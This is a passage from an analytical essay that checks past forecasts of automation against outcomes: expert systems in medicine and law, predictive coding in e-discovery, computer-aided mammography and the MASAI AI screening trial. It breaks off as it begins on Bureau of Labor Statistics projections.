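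Szolovits and Pauker's *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* says that the first expert systems matched human experts on narrow but difficult tasks. The most famous medical one, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for infections, but doctors did not adopt it. It also could not handle questions outside its subject. When its builders demonstrated it to the computer scientist John McCarthy, he typed "Did the patient die?" and the program could not answer because it had no rules about death.

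A less famous related program lasted much longer. In 1976 Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, and the programmer Penny Nii spent three weeks with a lung specialist in San Francisco, going through about 200 of his cases and turning his interpretations of breathing tests into some 400 rules. The hospital licensed the rules to a maker of breathing-test machines in 1979. In 1996 Feigenbaum had trouble breathing, took the test at a Pentagon clinic and recognized his program's wording in the printout. This account is Feigenbaum's own, and he was guessing when he said that thousands of machines contained the program. But the 1987 review also lists breathing tests among the few medical uses of rule-based systems. The rules probably lasted because the way lungs work, unlike tax law, doesn't change from year to year, and because the program interpreted a test that doctors were already ordering.

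The doctor at the Pentagon described the printout to Feigenbaum as artificial intelligence. Other automated diagnosis is no longer called that. Greene and Lea (2019), in *Digital Futures Past*, observe that electrocardiogram machines have produced automated readings since the 1960s, and that nobody now thinks of this as computer diagnosis. These readings are a success, but they came before expert systems, so they can't count in favour of forecasts about expert systems.

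By 2000 computers had extended physicians' memories more than their reasoning. The inventor Vladimir Zworykin had predicted in 1964 that electronic memories could supplement a doctor's own, and MEDLINE, an electronic index of medical research, had since become the standard way to search the literature. Schwartz's "extension of the physician's intellect" had also come true, if read loosely. His prediction of "largely replacing" had come true only for a few narrow tasks, such as reading breathing tests and electrocardiograms.

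### Law

Law looked like an easy subject for expert systems because statutes already consist of rules. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, recalls that research funders in the 1980s thought the job would be simple. They believed a builder could translate legislation into a formal language, or have some experts spend a few days setting out the rules, and then add a way for users to ask questions. They expected this to give everyone good, cheap legal advice.

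Many of these systems never became available for outsiders to test, but the lawyers Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind published theirs, the Latent Damage System, in 1988 as two floppy disks and a book. It dealt with how long an owner has to sue over damage that stays hidden for years, such as a crack in a building's foundations. It covered six pages of dense legislation and was meant for lawyers.

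Leith thinks that people did not use the legal expert systems that supposedly worked, and that these were generally little better than checklists. He had opposed the idea since the 1980s and gives no count of users, so this is an informed critic's opinion, but his explanation is persuasive. A program can apply a time limit, but the two sides in a lawsuit may disagree about when an owner should have noticed a crack, and the program's output will not settle that dispute. When Leith and a colleague interviewed barristers, the lawyers who argue cases in British courts, they found that knowledge of procedure was more useful to them than knowledge of the law's content, and that they worried constantly about the facts. A program that listed legal rules did not help them with procedure or facts.

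By 2000 most researchers had replaced the term "legal expert system" with "decision support system" and lowered their expectations to match, so decision support should not count as a late success for the original forecast. The British government's Alvey Programme spent £200 million on computing research, including legal expert systems. Leith also argues that the programme drew effort away from legal search engines and citation tools, which researchers had begun developing in the 1970s.

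### Whether tax software changes the score

Defenders of expert systems can argue that the successful ones are still widely used but no longer called AI. The best example is TurboTax, which Americans use to prepare their own tax returns. At the 2018 reunion, Feigenbaum said that when he was writing a book on expert systems in the 1980s, TurboTax was the most widely distributed one ever, with millions of copies. Harmon had interviewed the man who built it and agreed that its makers had presented it as an expert system, though "probably an expert system filled with flaws". Neither knew how the current version worked, but Feigenbaum guessed that it still ran on rules. Another participant mentioned that TurboTax was still advertised as using AI.

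Whether tax software is an expert system depends on the definition. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), who worked in the field, did not count a payroll program with built-in tax rules as a "knowledge-based system", a term that means nearly the same thing. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins distinguished expert systems by whether the programmer states the expertise explicitly or buries it in step-by-step instructions. By that test, a program that stores the three rent rules as a list is an expert system, but one that builds the same logic into its calculations is not, even if both produce the same $200 figure for the translator.

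What software does matters more for judging a forecast of adoption than how its programmers arranged the rules. Tax software takes a user's answers, applies rules that once required an expert and gives a result that people act on, so it should count as a success. Its publisher can also sell a new edition every year and use the income to pay people to update the rules, whereas many in-house systems ended because they depended on someone at the company continuing to maintain them.

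How much tax software changes the score depends on what is counted. If 33 of 100 catalogued systems were thriving in 1992, adding tax software makes it 34 of 101, which is still about a third. TurboTax might, however, have had more users than all the catalogued systems combined. Three million copies at an assumed price of $50 would add $150 million to a market that fell about $3.6 billion short of the forecast. The forecasts for accounting were also about accountants' own work, and most people who buy TurboTax are not accountants. We would need employment records to tell whether it took work away from paid tax preparers.

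An expert system that survives under another name counts as a success only if the expert system itself is what survived. Nokia's program for designing radio circuits was still in use under a new owner in 2002, but only its graphical interface remained because the design rules had proved too hard to maintain. Nokia's project-planning program also went to another company, but its users had mostly ignored the automatic scheduling and arranged the tasks by hand.

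## Document review in law: test results and use in practice

Software that sorts documents for lawsuits had better prospects than the expert systems of the 1980s, because it learns from examples and nobody has to maintain thousands of rules. In 2011 two researchers reported that it could beat human reviewers, and in 2012 an American judge approved its use. Yet in early 2026 only about a third of respondents to an industry survey used it in most of their cases.

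### How the software sorts documents

Suppose a company has 560,000 emails and files and must hand over every one that concerns a price-fixing agreement. With technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, its lawyers would go through these steps:

1. They read a sample of the documents and label each one relevant or not relevant. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, put the usual size of this sample at one or two thousand.
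2. The software calculates which words and phrases are more common in the relevant documents and gives each a weight.
3. It uses the weights to score and rank the documents that nobody has read.
4. The lawyers label more documents and the software adjusts its weights, until the ranking stops improving.
5. The lawyers choose a cut-off score. Reviewers normally read the documents above it before handing them over, partly to take out confidential messages between the company and its lawyers.
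6. They read a random sample from below the cut-off to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

Suppose 60,000 documents score above the cut-off and 40,000 of them are relevant. Precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, is 67%. The lawyers sample 2,500 of the 500,000 documents below the cut-off and find that 50, or 2%, are relevant, which suggests that the software missed about 10,000. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software selected, is therefore 40,000 out of 50,000, or 80%. Because the number of missed documents is estimated from a sample, the true recall could easily be anywhere from 75% to 84%.

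The company could reach 100% recall by handing over every document, but precision would fall to 9% and its opponent would receive half a million useless ones. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) write in *Humans Against the Machines* that recall of 75% to 80% is typically appropriate when answering a request for documents.

*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a later version that needs less preparation. The software starts from a short query or a single relevant document. Lawyers label the documents it ranks highest, it ranks the rest again, and this repeats until the lawyers have seen nearly all the relevant ones.

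### What keyword search missed

Keyword search is the older way to search a large collection. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well it worked for the defense in a large corporate lawsuit, using an IBM search system that held just under 40,000 documents. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers had insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for as many new searches as they liked, and work on each request stopped only when the lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were good enough.

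Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not returned and had the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from. For the 40 requests they scored, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The recall figure was an upper limit, because the researchers looked for missed documents only in the parts of the collection where they expected to find many.

The lawyers thought they had found more than 75% because they saw only what the searches returned, and most of it was useful. Keyword search also requires searchers to guess the words that the writers used. A search for "price" and "agreement" won't find an email that mentions only "what we settled at lunch".

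Gerard Salton, an expert on text search, objected that the paralegals could have found more relevant documents by searching more broadly and accepting more irrelevant results. He may have been right, but lawyers who believe they have already found three-quarters of the relevant documents have no reason to broaden a search.

### Software against human reviewers

Having people read everything doesn't solve the problem either. In one study, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation and agreed on only 28% of those that at least one team had marked relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2011) calculated this figure from the study's results for their paper *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*.

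Grossman and Cormack's comparison used a 2009 research contest with 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The organizers wrote mock requests for documents. Law students and professional reviewers judged samples of the collection, and a senior lawyer for each request ruled on any judgments that the contestants appealed. Grossman and Cormack used these final judgments to score both the contestants and the human reviewers. They chose five of the contestants' results, four from Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo and one from H5, a San Francisco company.

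| Subject of the request | Human reviewers | Recall: software team | Recall: reviewers | Precision: software team | Precision: reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under a certain accounting rule | Students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
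| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The software teams' advantage in average precision is far too large to be chance. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant, although the software teams clearly did better on two requests. Some human errors were hard to excuse. On the request about destroying documents, a professional reviewer rejected an email whose author wrote, "I'll be shredding 'till 11am."

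Waterloo's team spent about 30 hours on each request. One person reading the whole collection at 22 seconds a document, the team's pace in the slower stage of its work, would have needed about 5,100 hours.

The most thorough criticism of this study comes from Keeling and colleagues, a law firm partner, a lawyer at AT&T and two consultants who use predictive coding in almost all their cases. They object that Grossman and Cormack picked the two best of eleven teams. The average recall for all 24 entries in the contest was 41.4%, well below the human reviewers' 59.3%. That comparison is a little unfair to the software, because it includes two requests for which Grossman and Cormack gave no human results, and on one of these every entry had recall below 8%. Without those two requests, the software teams' average recall rises to 49%, which is still lower than the reviewers', but their precision,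 at 56%, is higher than the reviewers'.

The critics also point out that people on the software teams checked the output before submitting it, so some of the precision came from human review. At Waterloo, a person had looked at every document the team submitted. The objection is fair against handing over documents unread, but much weaker against the way lawyers normally use the method, with a human check at the end. H5's result, one of the five, does not really test software that learns from labels, because H5 relied on large numbers of narrow search queries.

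Inexperience is unlikely to explain the reviewers' low recall in this contest, even though some of them were volunteer law students. The students found 76% and 80% of the relevant documents on their two requests, while the professionals found as little as 25% on theirs. This doesn't show that students are better, because the requests differed.

The appeals are a more serious problem. The software teams could appeal against the human reviewers' judgments, but the reviewers could not reply. The teams won about 90% of their appeals, perhaps because the reviewers had made many mistakes, or because the senior lawyers deciding the appeals heard only one side. Grossman and Cormack examined relevant documents that reviewers had rejected on two of the requests, and judged 65% of the rejections to be clear errors and only 4% debatable. This supports the first explanation, although Cormack had entered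 the contest himself.

In their own test, Keeling and colleagues used a real case with more than 10 million documents. The software selected a set with 75% recall and 81% precision, and reviewers then removed documents they considered irrelevant. The researchers report that this raised precision to 96.4%, but that figure is the share of sampled documents that the reviewers had not wrongly removed. The published counts imply a precision of about 89%, so the reviewers improved precision by roughly half as much as reported.

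Grossman and Cormack showed that a skilled team with good software can match or beat ordinary reviewers while reading less than 2% of the documents. They did not show that an average team can do it, and the other contestants' results suggest that many could not. The study was a sound forecast of what a skilled team could do with the method, but weaker evidence of what a typical law firm would get from buying the software.

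### What people expected in 2011 and 2012

On March 4, 2011, the *New York Times* published John Markoff's article "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) reproduces the article's main example. In 1978, television studios paid more than $2.2 million to have six million documents examined for a lawsuit. In January 2011, a company in California helped analyze 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. The cost per document fell from about 37 cents to less than 7, even before adjusting for inflation.

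The boldest forecast in the article came from Mike Lynch, the founder of Autonomy, which sold e-discovery software. *law jobs evaporating right before your very eyes* (2011) quotes his estimate that the move from manual to electronic discovery would let one lawyer do work that had once required 500, and that the newest software could then halve the number of lawyers again. He also thought the American legal sector would "likely employ fewer, not more, people" in the future.

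Lynch gave no date for these predictions. His ratio of 500 to one was high but not absurd as a claim about capability, since Waterloo's team had used about one hour for every 170 that a full reading would have taken. His wider forecast about legal jobs didn't follow from that ratio, which applied to only one task, and it has failed so far, since the United States has more lawyers now than in 2011.

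The computer scientist Tom Mitchell was more careful in the same article. He predicted that over the next ten years computers would go from not understanding language to understanding "quite a bit" about it. This prediction about capability came true roughly on time.

Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, doubted that e-discovery had much to do with young lawyers' trouble finding work. He blamed the recession, and then law schools that had admitted too many students. The dates support him, since the 250 largest American firms laid off 5,259 lawyers in 2009, three years before any court approved predictive coding. Liberman also suggested that cheaper legal work might lead to more lawsuits.

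One of his readers, Dave Lewis, commented that the technology was far ahead of the law and that everyone was "somewhat nervously waiting for judicial guidance". Judge Andrew Peck gave that guidance on February 24, 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails. He ruled that computer-assisted review was an acceptable way to search for relevant documents in appropriate cases. He cited Grossman and Cormack's study but declined to approve in advance the defendants' plan to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails.

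Many lawyers, including Peck, expected the ruling to change how they worked. eDiscovery Today (2022) quotes him as saying that five or more years earlier he had thought "everyone would be using" the method within five years, and that people would by then be discussing an even newer technology. He admitted that use was much lower than he had predicted.

### How many people use it

The trade blog eDiscovery Today has surveyed its industry every year since 2021. The figures below come from the blog's 2022 and 2026 reports and from Austin (2021), *Learning to Trust TAR as Much as Keyword Search*. TAR stands for technology-assisted review.

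| Survey | Use it in all or most cases | Use it in very few or no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31.1% | 32.8% |
| 2022 | 25.9% | 36.3% |
| 2026 | 34.4% | 26.9% |

Routine use rose by 3.3 percentage points in five years, which is small enough to be chance. The share who hardly use the method fell by more, and that change is more likely to be real. Peck made his forecast in 2017 at the latest, so "everyone" should have been using the method by 2022. That was still far from true in 2026, so adoption is taking at least nine years, or 1.8 times the five he predicted.

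These figures probably overstate use among lawyers in general. Of the 559 people who answered the latest survey, 37.4% worked for software or service providers and only 30.1% for law firms, according to eDiscovery Today (2026). Lawyers who read a blog about e-discovery are also more likely than other lawyers to know how to use the software.

In another way, the survey may understate how much the software does. It measures use by the number of cases, which differ enormously in size. A firm that used the software in its ten largest cases out of a hundred would have to answer "very few", even if those ten contained most of the documents it reviewed that year. The 34.4% is therefore not the share of documents that software sorts.

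The newer technology that Peck expected has arrived in the form of generative AI. A lawyer can describe in ordinary words what makes a document relevant, and the model checks each document against that description. Lawyers don't have to label a thousand examples first, but they still need a sample to estimate recall. In the 2026 survey, only three years after ChatGPT's release, 17.7% of respondents used generative AI in all or most of their cases, about half the figure for predictive coding. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people also use generative AI for other parts of e-discovery.

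A survey by Disco, which sells e-discovery software, had similar results. According to Above the Law, 35% of its 112 respondents had brought generative AI into their routine legal work to at least some extent. In the eDiscovery Today survey, 37.4% of respondents expected generative AI to transform e-discovery during 2026, and another 23.3% thought it already had. Neither answer can be shown to be wrong, because the survey did not define "transform".

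### Why lawyers leave it out

Hourly billing is the most familiar explanation, and it may be why law firms were slow to start using the software. But it can't explain why people at software and consulting companies, who make up half of eDiscovery Today's respondents, don't report near-universal use. A firm that charges by the hour loses income when software shortens the work, and one respondent to the Disco survey said that "speed will reduce revenue". Remus and Levy add that partners in a law firm pay for new technology out of their own profits. Clients have the opposite interest, and had been pushing review work out to cheaper contract lawyers since well before 2012. Courts also set deadlines that leave little time for running up hours.

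In 2021 Peck blamed the parties requesting documents, saying they demanded so much involvement in the process, and such complicated checks, that their opponents were discouraged from using the software. Lawyers who search by keyword face fewer such demands, although Blair and Maron's result gives little reason to trust keyword searches more. Peck's own ruling may have contributed to the demands, since he gave the defendants' openness about their method as one reason for approving it. He later ruled, in *Hyles v. New York City*, that a court could not force a party to use the software, so requesting parties can make it troublesome to use but can't insist on it. Austin's article is a sponsored post for H5, which has an interest in fewer demands, but Peck had seen these disputes as a judge.

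Lawyers also worry about accidentally handing over a confidential message between a client and its lawyer, which the opponent may then be able to use. Keeling and colleagues consider this a strong reason not to rely on software alone. It is a weaker reason to avoid the software altogether, because reviewers can still read the documents it selects, although reading them all reduces the saving.

In small cases the method may not be worth the trouble. Labeling 2,000 documents to train the software is 40% of the reading in a case with 5,000 documents, but less than half a percent in a case with 500,000. Cormack and Grossman's continuous method reduces this work, but in 2021, six years after it became available, fewer than a third of respondents reported routine use.

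Some lawyers don't know how to use the software, and learning takes time that they can't bill. In the 2026 survey, 22.2% named lawyers' lack of competence in e-discovery as the problem that people discuss too little. But most respondents are specialists, many of whom sell these services. Small cases and disputes over disclosure better explain why this group sometimes doesn't use the software, because they can deter even people who understand it.

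### A forecast from lawyers' bills

Markoff returned to the subject about five years later in an article called "The End of Lawyers? Not So Fast". According to CloudNine's *The Age of eDiscovery Automation May Be Upon Us*, he drew on an early version of Remus and Levy's study, which estimated how much of lawyers' time automation could save.

Remus and Levy analyzed invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015. The bills for 2014 alone came to $2.31 billion. Each entry had a task code, so the researchers could calculate how lawyers divided their time. At firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, document review took 4.1% of billed hours. Even associates in their first two years spent only 8.5% of their billed hours on it.

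They then sorted the tasks by how far software could take them over, and assumed a saving in lawyers' time for each group. For document review they deliberately chose a high figure, 85%, which would let one lawyer do the work of about seven. The other two figures came from studies of a bank's paperwork and of electronic medical records, so they are rough guesses for law.

| Group of tasks | Share of hours | Assumed saving on the tasks | Saving in total hours |
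|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Legal analysis, drafting, research and similar work | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5% |
| Court work, legal writing, advising clients and similar work | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |

These add up to 13.8%, which Remus and Levy give as 13%. They thought firms could realistically adopt the technology over five years, which would cut demand for lawyers' hours by 2.5% a year if the amount of legal work stayed the same. Document review, the subject of the headlines, accounts for only a quarter of the saving.

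Remus and Levy think the share for document review is low probably because firms had already passed the work to contract lawyers, whose hours are missing from the data. They doubt that software had already taken over most of it, because the share was only 6% in 2012, the year of the *Da Silva Moore* ruling. The contract lawyers were the "armies" in Markoff's headline, so the method leaves out the people most at risk.

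It is unclear what happened to the contract lawyers, because two sources give different accounts and neither includes a count. People in the industry told Remus and Levy that software had replaced some of them, but that growth in the number of documents had kept employment steady. Keeling and colleagues quote a job site for contract lawyers, which reported that the need for large numbers of them had "dwindled".

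The five years in Remus and Levy's forecast ended in 2022, counting from its publication in 2017. They were cautious about the effect on jobs, but they expected lawyers to adopt the tools much faster than they did. In the 2022 survey, only 25.9% of respondents used predictive coding, the most advanced of the tools Remus and Levy considered, in all or most of their cases.

Checking the 13% estimate would require a new set of invoices, sorted by the same tasks. A rise in the number of lawyers doesn't refute it, because Remus and Levy assumed a constant amount of work. Slow adoption would also have made the effect smaller. If lawyers had used all the tools to the same extent as predictive coding (25.9%), and savings were proportional to use, hours would have fallen by roughly 3.4% over the five years, or 0.7% a year. Growth in legal work of less than 1% a year would have been enough to hide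 this decline in the employment records.

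## Computer-aided mammography: quick adoption without the expected benefit

Most of the tools described so far caught on more slowly than their supporters expected, but computer-aided detection for mammograms spread quickly. American radiologists used it on about 5% of older women's screening mammograms in 2001 and about 74% in 2008, a much faster rise than predictive coding has had among lawyers. Buyers expected the software to help find more cancers, but in ordinary practice it didn't.

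### What the software did and what it promised

A screening mammogram is a set of breast X-rays, usually four, of a woman with no symptoms. The early software examined a scanned copy and marked places that might be cancer, mainly clusters of tiny calcium deposits and dense areas of tissue. The radiologist first read the films unaided, then looked at the marks and decided whether any justified recalling the woman for more tests.

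The FDA approved the first computer-aided mammography system, the ImageChecker, on June 26, 1998, about six months after receiving the application. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that radiologists who had been finding about 80 of every 100 cancers were expected to find almost 88 with the system.

Expectations like this came from studies of selected mammograms. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) examined whether the software could mark cancers that radiologists had missed. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had all been passed as normal, although 31 of the women later turned out to have cancer. With the software, the radiologists spotted 42% of the cancers instead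 of 32%, but they also wanted to recall 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%.

### Medicare pays extra

In 2000 Congress required Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to cover the software. Manufacturers considered Medicare coverage critical and lobbied for it, according to research led by Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, and described in Health Imaging's *AIM*. Members of Congress may also have feared appearing to deny women an advance against breast cancer, and they had no technology-assessment office to consult because Congress had closed its own in 1995.

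Medicare raised the payment in 2002, and in 2003 it paid $19.13 per mammogram on top of the usual fee. Installing the software could cost more than $100,000, according to MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). At the 2003 rate, a practice would recover $100,000 after about 5,200 Medicare mammograms, or 100 a week for a year. Private insurers also paid extra.

Use then rose quickly. The table combines Fenton's figures with those from NEJM Clinician and *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010).

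| Year | Medicare screening mammograms read with the software | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Health Imaging |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Health Imaging |
| 2006 | 60.5% | NEJM Clinician |
| 2008 | 74% | *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* |

Some sources also give a figure of 92% for 2016, but this is the share of digital mammography facilities that used the software. According to Radiology Business, that share was 91.4% in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Because it was already high in 2008 and hardly changed afterwards, later growth in the software's use probably came from other facilities replacing film with digital equipment.

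The timing suggests that payment mattered a great deal, since hardly anyone used the software in the three years after approval. Private offices also used it more than hospitals in 2008 (81% against 70%), which fits the idea that doctors who owned their practice had more to gain from the fee. But no group of American practices went without the payment for comparison, and digital mammography was spreading in the same years, which made the software easier to use because nobody had to scan films.

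### Results in ordinary practice

Researchers from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries, tested the software's effect in two studies. In the first, published in 2007, they followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during that time, so the researchers could compare results before and after. In the second, published in 2015, they used digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and compared 495,818 that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 that they read without it.

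| Measure | 2007 study: before | 2007 study: after | 2015 study: without | 2015 study: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The 2007 study clearly showed the software's drawbacks. After adopting it, the seven facilities recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and performed 20% more biopsies. The study measured the benefit less precisely, because only 156 of the mammograms read with the software belonged to women with cancer. The true share of cancers found could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%, a range that includes the 88% buyers had hoped for. Supporters of the software could also argue that radiologists were still learning to use it.

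The 2015 study answered both objections. It included more than 3,000 cancers, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. The extra false alarms had disappeared, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks, but radiologists using the software still found no more cancers overall. They found more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which is less dangerous than invasive cancer) but no more invasive cancers.

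Some of the radiologists in the 2015 study read mammograms both with and without the software. They found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers urged caution because this result comes from a subgroup, and these radiologists read relatively few mammograms without the software. The result is better evidence that the software didn't help than that it did harm. The researchers put the software's cost at more than $400 million a year.

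### Why the tests were misleading

About a quarter of the women in the 2003 test had cancer, compared with roughly five in 1,000 at an ordinary screening. In the test, the software led to about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. If it raised recall rates by the same amounts among women with and without cancer at an ordinary screening of 2,000 women, radiologists would find one more cancer and recall 140 more healthy women. The 2007 study's estimate from real screening was similar, at 157 women recalled for each additional cancer.

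Because cancer is rare, the marks are also hard to use. At two to four marks per woman, a radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms has to consider 2,000 to 4,000 marks. Even on the most optimistic view of the software, only one of the 1,000 women has a cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. A program can mark that cancer correctly, and so do well in a test of its marks, but the radiologist may still dismiss the mark along with thousands of false ones.

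Radiologists also reacted to the absence of marks. Patient Care Online reports a study in which they found 37.4% of the cancers the software left unmarked when they read without it, but only 30.1% when they used it. For cancers the software did mark, the share hardly changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%. The procedure was to read the films first and use the marks only to add suspicions, so a radiologist who followed it could not have lost any cancers this way. Some apparently took an unmarked film as reassurance, which was risky because the software had marked only 16 of the 31 cancers in the 2003 test.

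### The end of the extra payment

Medicare's payment for the software had fallen to about $7 per mammogram by 2015. In 2017, a single fee for a screening mammogram replaced the separate billing codes, and it was lower than the two old fees combined, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*. Practices then received the same amount whether or not they used the software.

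The codes disappeared because the software had become routine, not because of the poor results. *CPT 2017 Radiology Code Changes* (2017), in the American Medical Association's billing guide *CPT Assistant*, explains that the new codes combined pairs of services that doctors performed together at least 75% of the time. *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), in the same guide, describes the combination of mammography and detection software as "the current standard of care". Payment had helped make the software common, and its common use then became a reason to treat it as a normal part of the examination, a year after the larger study had found no benefit.

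The 2016 adoption figures predate this change, so they can't show whether practices would have kept the software without the extra money. Many may have had little reason to remove it, since they had already paid to install it.

In 1998, it would have been correct to predict that radiologists would use the software on most American screening mammograms within ten years, but wrong to predict that it would raise the number of cancers found by a tenth. The adoption figures would have seemed to support both predictions. One case can't show how often payment drives adoption before the evidence supports it, but this one does show that a tool can be widely used without working as predicted.

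### Deep learning in a randomized trial

Newer programs use deep learning, and the Swedish trial in which AI examined each mammogram first, called MASAI, tested one of them much more rigorously. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The women were ordinary participants in a public screening program, so the trial avoided the problem of a sample rich in cancers.

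The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist. For every 100 women, that means about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, close to the 44% the trial reported.

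The software also marked suspicious areas, as the ImageChecker had done. The trial therefore can't show how much of any improvement came from the marks and how much from telling radiologists which mammograms were most suspicious.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
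| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, and the others from Gommers and colleagues. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, matter because they tend to be aggressive and include cancers that radiologists missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases" because there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, since the trial's results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20%, and it narrowly did so.

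The rise in the share of cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would presumably have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have harmed the woman. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. If the panel is right, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

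Even without that evidence, the results are much better than those of the old software. The trial's higher detection rate held for invasive cancers, and false alarms did not increase. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar results from a German study of 463,094 women, in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women when using AI. That study was not randomized, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

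The programs still miss many of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of more than half of those women.

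### Adoption of the newer systems

Many Swedish regions were already using AI in screening when the final MASAI results appeared in January 2026, according to Lund University. Some of them therefore started before anyone knew how AI affected interval cancers, though they had earlier results from the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

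These health services have a reason to adopt the software even if nobody pays them extra for it, because radiologists are scarce and the software lets a screening program drop most second readings. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to drop and the 44% reduction doesn't apply.

Other countries are moving more slowly than Sweden. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). England began a three-year, £10 million trial with nearly 700,000 women the next month, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, and the National Health Service (NHS) will change its practice only if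 AI proves as safe and effective as the current method, Xinhua reports. If the NHS waits for the trial to finish, routine use in England can't begin before late 2029, more than eight years after the first women joined the Swedish trial.

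## Job projections and automation-risk scores against employment records

Every year, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead for more than 800 occupations. When the ten years are over, it compares some of these projections with actual employment. Automation-risk scores, a newer kind of forecast, estimate how likely it is that machines could do an occupation's tasks. Employment records now cover enough years to check many of the bureau's projections and to judge how useful the best-known scores were.

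### From the whole economy to one occupation

The bureau first projects the labor force and the economy as a whole, then each industry's output and employment, and finally how each industry's jobs will be divided among occupations. An occupation can therefore grow because its industry grows or because it takes a larger share of the industry's jobs. Suppose a legal industry has 1 million jobs and paralegals hold 20% of them, or 200,000. If the bureau expects the industry's employment to grow by 10% and the paralegals' share to fall to 19% because software speeds up their research, it will project 209,000 paralegals, a rise of 4.5%.

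New technology affects the projection mainly through that share. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) uses case studies of occupations to explain how the Bureau of Labor Statistics allows for AI. The bureau generally assumes that technology displaces workers gradually because, according to its overview of the 2024–34 projections, displacement has typically taken longer than technologists expected. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so that the projections show long-term change and ignore recessions.

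### How the bureau scores itself

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 and the bureau's evaluation for the preceding decade give these results:

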